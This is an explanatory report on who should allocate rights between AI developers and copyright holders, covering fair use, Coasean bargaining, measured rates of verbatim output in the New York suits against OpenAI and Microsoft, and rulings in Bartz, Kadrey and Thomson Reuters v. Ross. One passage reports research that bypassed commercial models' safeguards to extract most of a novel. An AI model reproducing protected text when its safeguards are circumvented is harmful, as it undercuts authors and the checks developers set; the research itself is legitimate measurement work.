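# Courts or Legislatures: Who Should Allocate Property Rights Between AI Developers and Copyright Holders?

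## What is being allocated, and who could allocate it?

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over certain uses of it for a limited time. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from very large collections of text, pictures and sound, much of it under copyright. Developers, the companies and groups that train these models or sell products built on them, have often copied this material without asking the rights holders, the authors, publishers and others who own the copyrights. Many rights holders have sued. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) puts the number of active American copyright suits over generative AI at nearly one hundred.

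Somebody has to decide whether developers may use these works freely, must pay for them, or must ask first, and how much of a work an AI product may repeat word for word.

### What copyright covers and what it leaves free

Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, to prepare derivative works from it (translations, abridgments and other adaptations) and to distribute copies to the public. For some kinds of work, the owner also has the exclusive right to perform or display the work publicly. The owner may authorise others to do these things or refuse permission.

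The right is narrower than the list suggests, because it covers only the author's original expression. Section 102(b) of Title 17 excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries, however the author describes them. Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction. A newspaper may report the findings of a rival's year-long investigation the next morning in its own words, but it may not reprint the rival's paragraphs. Style is also unprotected, as *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) notes in its summary of the law, so a novel does not infringe merely by imitating a living writer's style. But a copy with many small changes still infringes if it remains substantially similar to the protected parts of the original.

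Developers rely heavily on this distinction. Meta, for instance, told the U.S. Copyright Office that training is meant to identify patterns of language across a broad body of content, not to reproduce anyone's expression. But a developer cannot extract those patterns without first copying the whole text, including its expression. Section 102(b) leaves facts and style free for anyone to learn, but it does not settle whether a company may copy millions of complete works to learn them.

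### The points at which a developer copies

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training*, which the U.S. Copyright Office released in May 2025, examines how each step in making a model involves the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Three stages matter most.

In the first stage, collection, a developer downloads works, moves them between storage systems, converts them to other formats and filters them into subsets. Each step makes copies, sometimes several of the same work. The Pile, a public dataset used to train several language models, contains duplicates of documents from many of its sources, including a collection of full-length books. Most commenters to the Office accepted or did not dispute that collection involves reproduction.

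In the next stage, training, the developer copies the dataset to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. After each batch, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the long lists of numbers that determine what the model produces. The copies in each batch may last only moments. A harder question is whether the finished weights contain copies. Models sometimes store a training text in a way that lets them reproduce it, which researchers call memorization. The Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights then amounts to copying the memorized work. Lee (2025) disagrees in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, arguing that memorization should not count as infringement unless the model produces a matching output. The disagreement matters in practice because, on the Office's reasoning, every download of a model with memorized text could be a new act of copying.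 Users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month, according to figures the Office took from the hosting site Hugging Face.

At the output stage, the product answers a user. Most answers repeat no protected work, but some do, word for word or nearly so. Court papers often call this regurgitation, or more plainly, verbatim output. It can come from memorization or from retrieval-augmented generation, in which the product looks up documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the prompt. Many products use this technique, which makes additional copies.

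A rule for one stage does not determine the rule for the others. The U.S. Department of Justice supported OpenAI's position in the New York litigation over its models in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), but it confined its argument to the copying done for training and accepted that each stage may raise distinct questions. Lee regards training as fair use but thinks that outputs substantially similar to a protected work may infringe. A decision-maker is therefore allocating a bundle of rights, and could give developers the right to train while leaving rights holders the right to stop verbatim output.

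### Fair use and the closed lists

Copying at any of these stages infringes on its face unless the developer has a licence or a defence. In the United States the main defence is fair use, a doctrine that judges invented and Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 107 tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
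2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The defendant has the burden of proving fair use, and courts have no formula for weighing the factors. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The more transformative the use, the more this factor favors the defendant. Courts assess each use separately because the same copy may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the foundation's licensing of a print of the musician Prince, which Warhol had made decades earlier from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, but did not consider whether making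 the print was fair. The foundation had licensed the print to illustrate a magazine, which was much the same purpose as the photograph's, and this counted against the foundation.

Congress deliberately left the fair use standard open. In a passage quoted by the Department of Justice, the House committee behind the 1976 Act wrote that it had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially during rapid technological change.

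Most other countries list the permitted exceptions to copyright. In European Union law, for example, the list is exhaustive, so a use outside it infringes however reasonable it looks, and judges can interpret the exceptions but not add new ones. A 2019 directive added exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. One is for research organisations, and the other is open to commercial users unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. Lawyers still dispute how far these exceptions cover AI training.

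The two systems may end up more alike than their forms suggest. *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* (Sag and Yu, 2025) surveyed a range of countries and found that the debate has moved from whether to allow unlicensed training to the circumstances in which to allow it. But the two systems still differ sharply in who may act first. A court applying an open standard can excuse a new kind of copying before the legislature has considered it, whereas under a closed list a new exception has to wait for lawmakers.

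### One publisher, then a million owners

Economists approach such conflicts through an argument in Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Coase argued that the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, and that the usual question of how to restrain the rancher is therefore the wrong one. In his example, a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping it costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he faces the same cost and keeps the same number of cattle.

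The argument also applies to training data. Suppose one publisher has an archive of a million articles, and training on it would earn one developer an extra $10 million. The publisher would lose readers, which might cost it $4 million or $14 million. All the figures here are invented. Assume also that bargaining costs nothing.

| Publisher's loss | If the publisher may refuse | If the developer may copy |
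| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 million | The developer pays between $4 million and $10 million, and copies | The developer copies and pays nothing |
| $14 million | The developer cannot offer enough, and does not copy | The publisher pays between $10 million and $14 million to prevent the copying |

In each row, the copying happens when it is worth more than it costs, regardless of who holds the right. The law still has to assign the right to someone initially, because otherwise there is nothing to trade, but that assignment affects only who pays whom.

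Even here, the result needs two qualifications. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed pointed out that what people will pay depends on how rich they are. A novelist who would never sell her right to refuse for $50,000 may be unable to raise that much to buy off a developer. The example also assumes that the archive already exists, but much of the case for copyright is that it gets archives written.

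Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties incur transaction costs in finding each other, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that both sides keep to it. With a single publisher, these might come to $100,000 in legal fees, which is trivial compared with a gain of $6 million.

Now suppose the million articles belong to a million different owners. Each article is worth $10 to the developer and using it costs its owner $4, so a deal would create $6 of value. If finding the owner and agreeing on terms costs $10 per article, nobody makes the deal. If the owners have the right to refuse, the developer does not train, even though training would have created value. Suppose instead that each owner loses $14 and the developer has the right to copy. Paying the developer to stop would create $4 of value per article, but the bargain would again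 cost $10, so the copying goes ahead even though it destroys value. In both cases the initial allocation remains in place, and whoever made it has in effect decided whether the developer trains.

Strategic behaviour is also more likely when there are many parties. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, imagined a town that would pay $10 million to turn 1,000 parcels of land into a park. Each parcel is worth $8,000 to its owner, so a sale would create a surplus of $2 million. But if enough owners hold out for a share of that surplus, the total price passes $10 million and the town gets no park. A single holdout has little power over an AI developer, because a language model can usually do without any given book, whereas the park needs every parcel. The paper also describes freeloading, which is a closer fit for training data. If authors had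 to pool their money to pay a developer not to use their work, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

Papers disagree about how large these costs are. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) treats connecting millions of scattered creators with dozens of AI companies as prohibitively expensive. *Position* (2026) replies that high transaction costs are a market design problem, which collective licences (one organisation licensing many owners' works together) already reduce, and that they do not justify copying without permission. *Market Design for AI* (2026) is more pessimistic about markets than either paper. In its model, strong rights for creators fail even when the parties reach agreement, mainly because of the AI companies' market power. In the single-publisher example, a dominant developer might hold the price close to $4 million. The parties would still make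 a deal for the archive, but the publisher would have less reason to commission the next one.

### Who holds the right, and how firmly

Calabresi and Melamed called the legal right at stake in a conflict like the one between AI developers and copyright holders an entitlement. Here, the entitlement is either the copyright holder's right to control a use of a work or the developer's right to make that use. Calabresi and Melamed separated the choice of who gets the entitlement from the choice of how the law protects it.

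A property rule protects an entitlement when anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder, in a voluntary deal, at a price the holder accepts. The state decides who owns the thing and then leaves its value to the parties. A liability rule protects it when someone may take it without consent on paying "an objectively determined value", which a court, an agency or a statute sets. The holder may protest that she would have asked for more, but the protest changes nothing. Each rule has its characteristic failure. Under a property rule a worthwhile transfer may never happen, for the reasons just given. Under a liability rule the official price may be wrong: a landowner who insists that his plot is worth $12,000 to him, when his neighbours sold theirs for $10,000, may be bluffing or may simply love the place, and an outsider can hardly tell which. (The paper's remaining category, the inalienable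 entitlement, which its holder may not sell at all, matters little for copyright in training data.)

The exclusive rights in section 106 look like a property rule in the rights holder's favour. A finding of fair use gives the entitlement to the developer for free. A compulsory licence is a statutory permission to use works without consent for a fee set by law. It leaves the entitlement with the rights holder but protects it only by a liability rule. People who argue over whether AI companies should "have to respect copyright" often fail to distinguish these positions.

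Who should make the choice is a separate question. A legislature can create a right to payment without a right to refuse, and a court can reach nearly the same result by awarding damages without forbidding the use. The choice can also be split between bodies. For example, a legislature could decide who owns the right and a tribunal could set the price.

### Who could decide

**Courts** can rule only on cases that parties bring to them. An American federal court can hold that a use was fair or infringing, award money, and order a defendant to stop. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties and may persuade other judges. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts beneath it, and a Supreme Court ruling on the Copyright Act holds nationwide until Congress changes the statute.

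**Legislatures** can change the law for everyone, including people who were never party to a lawsuit. The Constitution empowers Congress to secure exclusive rights to authors "for limited Times" to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Congress could use that power to write an exception for training, require consent, create a compulsory licence, or enact a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies that take specified precautions. It also has treaty obligations, chiefly under the Berne Convention on literary and artistic works, which takes effect in the United States only through domestic law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress consider frameworks for licensing, but suggested that the legislation should not address whether or when developers need a licence. Under that approach, Congress would help to build a licensing market while the courts decided which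 uses required a licence.

**Agencies** have whatever powers a statute gives them. On AI training, the Copyright Office has so far acted as an adviser, collecting comments and publishing an analysis that judges may find persuasive but need not follow. The Department of Justice can tell a court what it considers the government's interest to be, but the judge is free to disagree. In September 2026, it argued that training a language model on copyrighted text is fair use. Congress could also empower an agency to set fees or technical standards for AI.

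**Private bargaining** needs no official decision on each deal. A developer and a publisher can agree on a price, permitted uses and limits to verbatim output, and organisations such as the Copyright Clearance Center can grant licences for many owners at once. These contracts bind only those who join them, and the price depends partly on how each side expects a court to rule if talks fail. Contracts can also provide access that a fair use ruling would not. The Department of Justice noted that publishers have already sold developers specialised access to real-time and paywalled material, and could continue to do so even if training on text articles is fair use.

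## How often do AI products reproduce protected text word for word?

Judges, legislatures and companies drafting contracts need to know roughly how often AI products copy text verbatim, and how long the copied passages are, before they set a limit on it. In a group of New York lawsuits, the parties' experts have searched tens of millions of real conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for copied text and found very few matches. But computer scientists who set out to extract books from models have in some cases recovered almost the whole text.

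### Why models memorize, and how developers limit it

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in its training data, and each adjustment to its weights makes the correct token slightly more likely. One pass over a newspaper article barely changes what the model would write. But if the same passage turns up hundreds of times, in reprints, quotations and pirated copies, the adjustments add up until the model's best guess for each next word is the word in the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) measured this in models trained on a dataset called the Pile. Models were more likely to reproduce a passage when the dataset contained more copies of it, and larger models memorized more than smaller ones. The paper estimated that a model with six billion weights had memorized at least 1% of the dataset.

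Developers have their own reasons to avoid reproducing protected text. Microsoft argues in its *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in one of the New York cases, that a model is valuable because it can generalize beyond its training data, and that engineers therefore work to prevent memorization. They can remove duplicate documents before training. They can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to teach it to decline requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI says in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse such requests. Fine-tuning changes how the model tends to respond, but the memorized text may still be in the weights.

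Developers can also add a filter that compares each answer with an index of protected works before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if too many words in a row match. OpenAI built such a filter, according to a July court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the five groups of news publishers suing the company in New York. OpenAI also limits how many words from a single source can appear in an answer when ChatGPT browses the web.

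In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr, Nasr and colleagues built a filter that stopped every exact match, but their model still produced memorized passages with small alterations. Such passages can still infringe copyright. A filter like this may therefore reduce verbatim matches in a company's logs more than it reduces copying.

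### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Judge Sidney Stein now presides over that case together with suits by the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and book authors.

In May 2024 the publishers asked OpenAI for chat logs related to their content. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and replied that they had to be decompressed before anyone could search them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million and chose the conversations from a list of metadata.

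OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that concerned the publishers' work, while the publishers wanted all of it. On 10 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would expose the private conversations of millions of people with no connection to the lawsuit. Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

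OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or 1.2 per million conversations. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts reported similar or lower rates: 1.1 per million for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.2 for Ziff Davis, 0.08 for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.02 for The Intercept. The Intercept's rate would mean less than half a conversation in a sample of 20 million, so it presumably comes from a larger pool. OpenAI elsewhere refers to 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, or about 0.6 per million.

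OpenAI's 2025 objection contains a much higher figure, 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, but this is not a rate of verbatim copying. OpenAI wrote that the publishers "concede" that only this share potentially supports their claim of verbatim copying, but they did not concede a copying rate. Later in the same document, OpenAI describes the figure more exactly, as the publishers' estimate of how many conversations were likely to be responsive to their requests for evidence. Those requests covered any chat related to the publishers' content, so a user who asked for a summary of a Times investigation would presumably count. The publishers also made the estimate while they were still arguing for the larger sample, before anyone had searched the 20 million.

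### The attack on the sample

In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs filed a motion that makes several charges about how OpenAI handled the logs and asks the court to punish the company.

One concerns deletion. In May 2025 Wang had ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. This duty ended for new logs on 26 September 2025, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The publishers say that OpenAI did not comply while the order was in force, and that it deleted more than a million of the conversations they had chosen for the sample. OpenAI replaced those conversations, and also replaced 731,402 others because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at over two million, or 10% of the sample, although their itemised figures add up to about 1.7 million. They also argue that the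 replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages, which are the conversations most likely to contain current news articles.

The publishers also complain about redactions. The first version of the sample, which OpenAI produced in December 2025, had more than 19 billion, and Wang called the data "unusable". A cleaner version followed in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still hid some of their names and web addresses.

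The most damaging charge, if true, is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. OpenAI had been telling the court that searching its logs for the publishers' content would require a costly new system. But in April 2026 one of its employees testified that the company had compiled and de-identified a set of 78 million conversations, which the publishers date to June 2023, and another of 10 million. Together with the sample of 20 million, these sets come to 108 million, which probably explains that figure in OpenAI's brief. In earlier filings, OpenAI had told the court that the older sets came from the same body of conversations as the sample and were incomplete and unrepresentative.

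The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. In September 2026, with the motion still pending, the publishers held back their output claims against OpenAI until the court rules on it (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI used the count of 24 again in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

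Verbatim output would still be rare even if the million deleted conversations had contained it at a hundred times the measured rate. They would have added about 120 cases, bringing the total to 144, or 7.2 per million, which is six times OpenAI's figure.

A bigger problem is that some conversations could never have entered the sample. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, the court ordered a relevant test, under a protocol that required OpenAI to search users' prompts in a test sample and a control sample for the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall", and to report the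 number of hits. This appears to be the "spoliation sampling exercise" (spoliation is the destruction of evidence) that the publishers mention in their motion, but the result is blacked out in the public version.

### Copilot

Microsoft's figures come from the book authors' case. Shawn Shan, an expert for the authors, reviewed 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 responses with 30 words matching one of the authors' books, or 2.9 per million conversations. OpenAI's count is also 24, by coincidence. Shan found no match for 202 of the 212 books in the case.

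According to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*, Microsoft told the court that it gave the news publishers' expert 8.2 million logs containing keywords that pointed to the publishers' websites. These are apparently the same conversations, which were not a random sample. That selection should raise the rate for news articles. Its effect on the rate for books is unclear, because someone who asks about a Times article is not especially likely to want a chapter of a John Grisham novel. The sample may therefore be a poor guide to how people use Copilot with books.

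### From a rate to a number of cases

The table applies each rate to a hypothetical billion conversations. That is a realistic scale for a popular product, since OpenAI said ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of conversations a month in 2025.

| What the rate counts | Per million conversations | In a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim matches alleged by all experts (68 in 108 million) | 0.6 | 630 |
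| Verbatim matches found by OpenAI's expert (24 in 20 million) | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Copilot responses matching 30 words of a book (24 in 8.2 million) | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| Chats related to the publishers' content, low estimate (0.001%) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Chats related to the publishers' content, high estimate (0.006%) | 60 | 60,000 |

OpenAI's figure of 1,200 cases in a billion is based on only 24 cases, so even if the sample were perfectly random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 770 to 1,800 in a billion. The 60,000 figure is much larger because it includes every chat related to the publishers' work.

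The choice of denominator matters even more. Most people who use ChatGPT want help with things like an email or a spreadsheet, and counting those conversations makes the rate look tiny. If the publishers' estimate is right, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations related to their content, and 24 verbatim cases would be 2% to 12% of those. A company defending its product will quote the rate across all conversations, but a publisher would learn more from the second rate about what happens when people ask about its articles.

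The count also covers only five groups of publishers. OpenAI's expert did not look for song lyrics, novels or other newspapers, so the rate for all protected text must be at least as high and is probably much higher.

The count also depends on the minimum length of a match. Microsoft's figure uses a minimum of 30 words, about one long sentence. OpenAI's brief gives no minimum where it reports the 24 cases, but it puts the longest verbatim passages identified at 29 and 43 words. A 30-word minimum would exclude the 29-word passage, and a 50-word minimum would exclude every case. With a short enough minimum, verbatim overlap is common. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter, and found that up to 15% of the text consisted of strings of at least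 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Much of this would be stock phrasing that nobody owns. Counting only exact matches can also miss copying, because one changed word in the middle of a 50-word passage splits it into two short matches, and neither may reach the minimum.

### When someone is trying to get the text

All these figures come from ordinary use. The experts in the New York cases also tested what the models produced when someone deliberately looked for protected text.

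OpenAI's expert first submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a sample that small would probably contain no cases at a rate of 1.2 per million. He then used more than 9,400 prompts designed to draw out memorized text from 19 articles, one from each news outlet in the case, and recovered an average of 2.3% of an article's content. Experts for three of the publisher groups used over 250 million prompts and had access to models that the public cannot use. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works and, on average, less than 4.4% of each work from which they obtained any text.

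A small percentage can again mean a large number of articles. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land, and 2.6% of those would be about 157,000. But two-thirds of the articles appeared before 1981, and a 1941 page of sports results, for example, is unlikely to have many copies online for a model to memorize.

In the books case, Shan made about 5.3 million attempts, and fewer than 1% produced a match of 30 words. Microsoft pointed out that he had supplied the models with passages hundreds of words long from the books, so he already had the text he was trying to obtain.

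Academic researchers have chosen more famous books and recovered far more. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, tested dozens of books on more than a dozen models whose weights anyone can download. With the weights, they could give a model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (a little under 40 words), without waiting for it to produce them. Most models had memorized little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had at least an even chance of reproducing passages that made up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13%.

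Commercial products have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial products to measure how much of a book they could recover in long, nearly verbatim blocks. They obtained 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of one book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. The researchers used different settings for each product, so these percentages can't be used to rank them. The developers have since replaced all four models.

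These results are consistent with a finding in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria recorded that Llama would produce no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even in response to prompts designed to make it regurgitate them. Kadrey was a plaintiff, and the 0.13% for his novel fits that description well. The finding covers only what the experts in that case obtained from the plaintiffs' books. It does not establish how much Llama models might reproduce from other books, including those of J. K. Rowling, who was not a plaintiff.

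### Capacity and ordinary use

A model may be able to reproduce most of a novel yet almost never do so for its users. Few people want to read a novel as a long series of chatbot replies, and those who do not want to pay for one can borrow it from a library. The extraction studies are therefore consistent with the logs. The studies measure what a determined person can obtain, which also bears on whether the weights contain a copy, a question courts have begun to address. The logs are better evidence of whether a product is replacing sales, because lost sales depend on what users actually read.

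Extraction does not always require an expert who already has the book. Gemini and Grok produced most of a novel without any bypass, and someone can build a tool that makes extraction easy for others. According to PPC Land, the publishers cited third-party tools on OpenAI's platform with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". A low rate in past logs depends on who was using the product and which safeguards were in place, and either can change within months.

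Models with public weights have no central log of their use. A user can run Llama on a private computer, where Meta does not see the prompts or answers and cannot enforce an output filter. Nobody knows how often people obtain protected text this way, so a rule on verbatim copying by these models would have to rely on tests of whether they can reproduce such text.

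## What have courts decided so far?

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first American rulings on whether a company may train a generative language model on books without permission. Both developers won on training, but the judges, who ruled two days apart, disagreed about pirated copies and about what counts as harm to an author's market.

### Two rulings on books

*Bartz v. Anthropic* began in August 2024, when three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both the pirated and the scanned copies in a permanent library, from which its engineers picked books for training.

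Judge William Alsup assessed each of these uses separately. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who studies books to write something different. He also found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had paid for and the company did not pass the files on. He found that keeping the pirated books was not fair use, and ordered a trial over them. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the parties settled for $1.5 billion before that trial and that the court gave final approval in July 2026. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

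The authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user text copied from their books. Alsup assumed that the model had memorized some of their work, but Anthropic had placed a filter between the model and its users, and he said that infringing outputs would be a different case. His ruling therefore gives limited help to a developer whose product repeats protected text.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama in July 2023. Meta had looked into buying licences but, according to the opinion, learned that publishers often did not hold the right to license books for training because the individual authors had kept it. Meta then downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling before trial on points where the material facts are not in dispute. He agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, and he found that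 Llama reproduced too little of the authors' books to replace them.

Chhabria kept his ruling for Meta narrow. In his view, training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and Meta won because these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments". The case was not a class action, so the ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued. Another novelist could sue Meta over the same training and bring better evidence.

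The judges' disagreement over pirated copies has large practical consequences, because many early training datasets included pirated books. Alsup considered the purpose of Anthropic's library by itself, and concluded that the company had built it to have books without paying for them. He described pirating books that a company could have bought as "inherently, irredeemably infringing", and doubted that a later fair use could excuse it. Chhabria considered the download together with the training. Because Meta downloaded the books to train on them, he thought the purpose of the training also counted in favour of the download. The pirate source could still have mattered if Meta's downloads had helped to keep the pirate libraries going, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. The facts may explain part of the difference in outcome, since Anthropic kept books even after deciding not to train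 on them. Chhabria left undecided the plaintiffs' claim that Meta had also unlawfully distributed their books through file-sharing software, which often uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest.

The other disagreement concerns market dilution, the theory that AI output harms authors by flooding their market with competing works, even if those works copy no protected expression. Alsup rejected the theory, reasoning that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because AI lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He expected the harm to vary by author. AI novels would probably have little effect on Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep a promising new novelist from being noticed.

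Chhabria thought dilution would often win such cases for authors, but the plaintiffs had barely argued it. Meta's expert found no effect of Llama on sales of their books, and the plaintiffs offered no serious evidence in reply. Since Meta won anyway, the passages on dilution did not determine the result, and other judges are free to ignore them. The theory also departs from ordinary practice under the fourth fair use factor, where courts usually ask whether the defendant's copies replace the original. The Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a month earlier but acknowledged that it was "uncharted territory".

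The two judges agreed on one kind of harm. Both refused to count the fees that the authors said they had lost because developers had not licensed their books for training. Chhabria explained that this argument is circular, because a rights holder can always say that the defendant should have paid. If the missing payment counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the rights holder in every case. Fifteen months later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia took a different view of licensing.

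### Six years over Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* began before the generative AI boom. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to find court opinions. American court opinions are not copyrighted, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in each opinion, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright in those. Ross, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in plain English and return relevant passages from opinions.

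In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross trained its software on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. Its users saw only excerpts from a collection of about ten million opinions, never the headnotes.

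Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. The case went to Stephanos Bibas, an appeals court judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware. In September 2023 he left most of the dispute to a jury, including the question of fair use. He thought Ross's copying might be transformative if its software had only studied patterns of language, and that a jury should decide whether it had. But as the trial approached, he "studied the case materials more closely" and asked for new motions, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

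In February 2025 Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters without a jury. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled questions in the memos. Bibas compared the headnotes with the questions and the underlying opinions himself, and found that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them. He thought he needed no expert for this because he was himself "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes," a line quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

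Bibas had also changed his view of the law. In 2023 he had relied on older cases in which companies copied a rival's software to help make a new, compatible product. Now he thought those cases did not help Ross, because those companies, unlike Ross, had needed to copy the code to reach unprotected ideas inside it. He decided two of the four fair use factors for Thomson Reuters (the purpose of the use and its effect on the market) and two for Ross (the nature of the work and the amount taken). Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes the decision as the first by an American court to reach a conclusion on fair use for AI training data. Bibas warned that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

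On the market factor, Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". The law professor Matthew Sag complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that the opinion "barely engages with the relevant caselaw". But he thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable here because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

Bibas then allowed an appeal before trial, which federal courts reserve for questions on which judges could seriously disagree. He acknowledged that both of his main conclusions were "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

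While Ross was waiting for its hearing at the Third Circuit, the same appeals court set a promising precedent for it in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, decided in April 2026. The court favoured a website that had republished copyrighted building standards word for word, because local building codes had incorporated the standards and the site was telling people what the law was. In a transcript filed with the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer asks the judges to reverse Bibas based on that decision. Sterne Kessler doubted this argument in *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, because the owner of the standards in *UpCodes* had failed to prove that the site was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had better evidence, since Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched to it.

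On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although it appeared to concern the future of AI. The court first held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright. Ross had argued that they were too close to the opinions to qualify, because Westlaw instructs its editors to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote within 800 characters where possible. The court reasoned that editors still have to choose the point of law, decide how much background to include and make each headnote intelligible by itself, and that those choices supplied the small amount of creativity the law requires.

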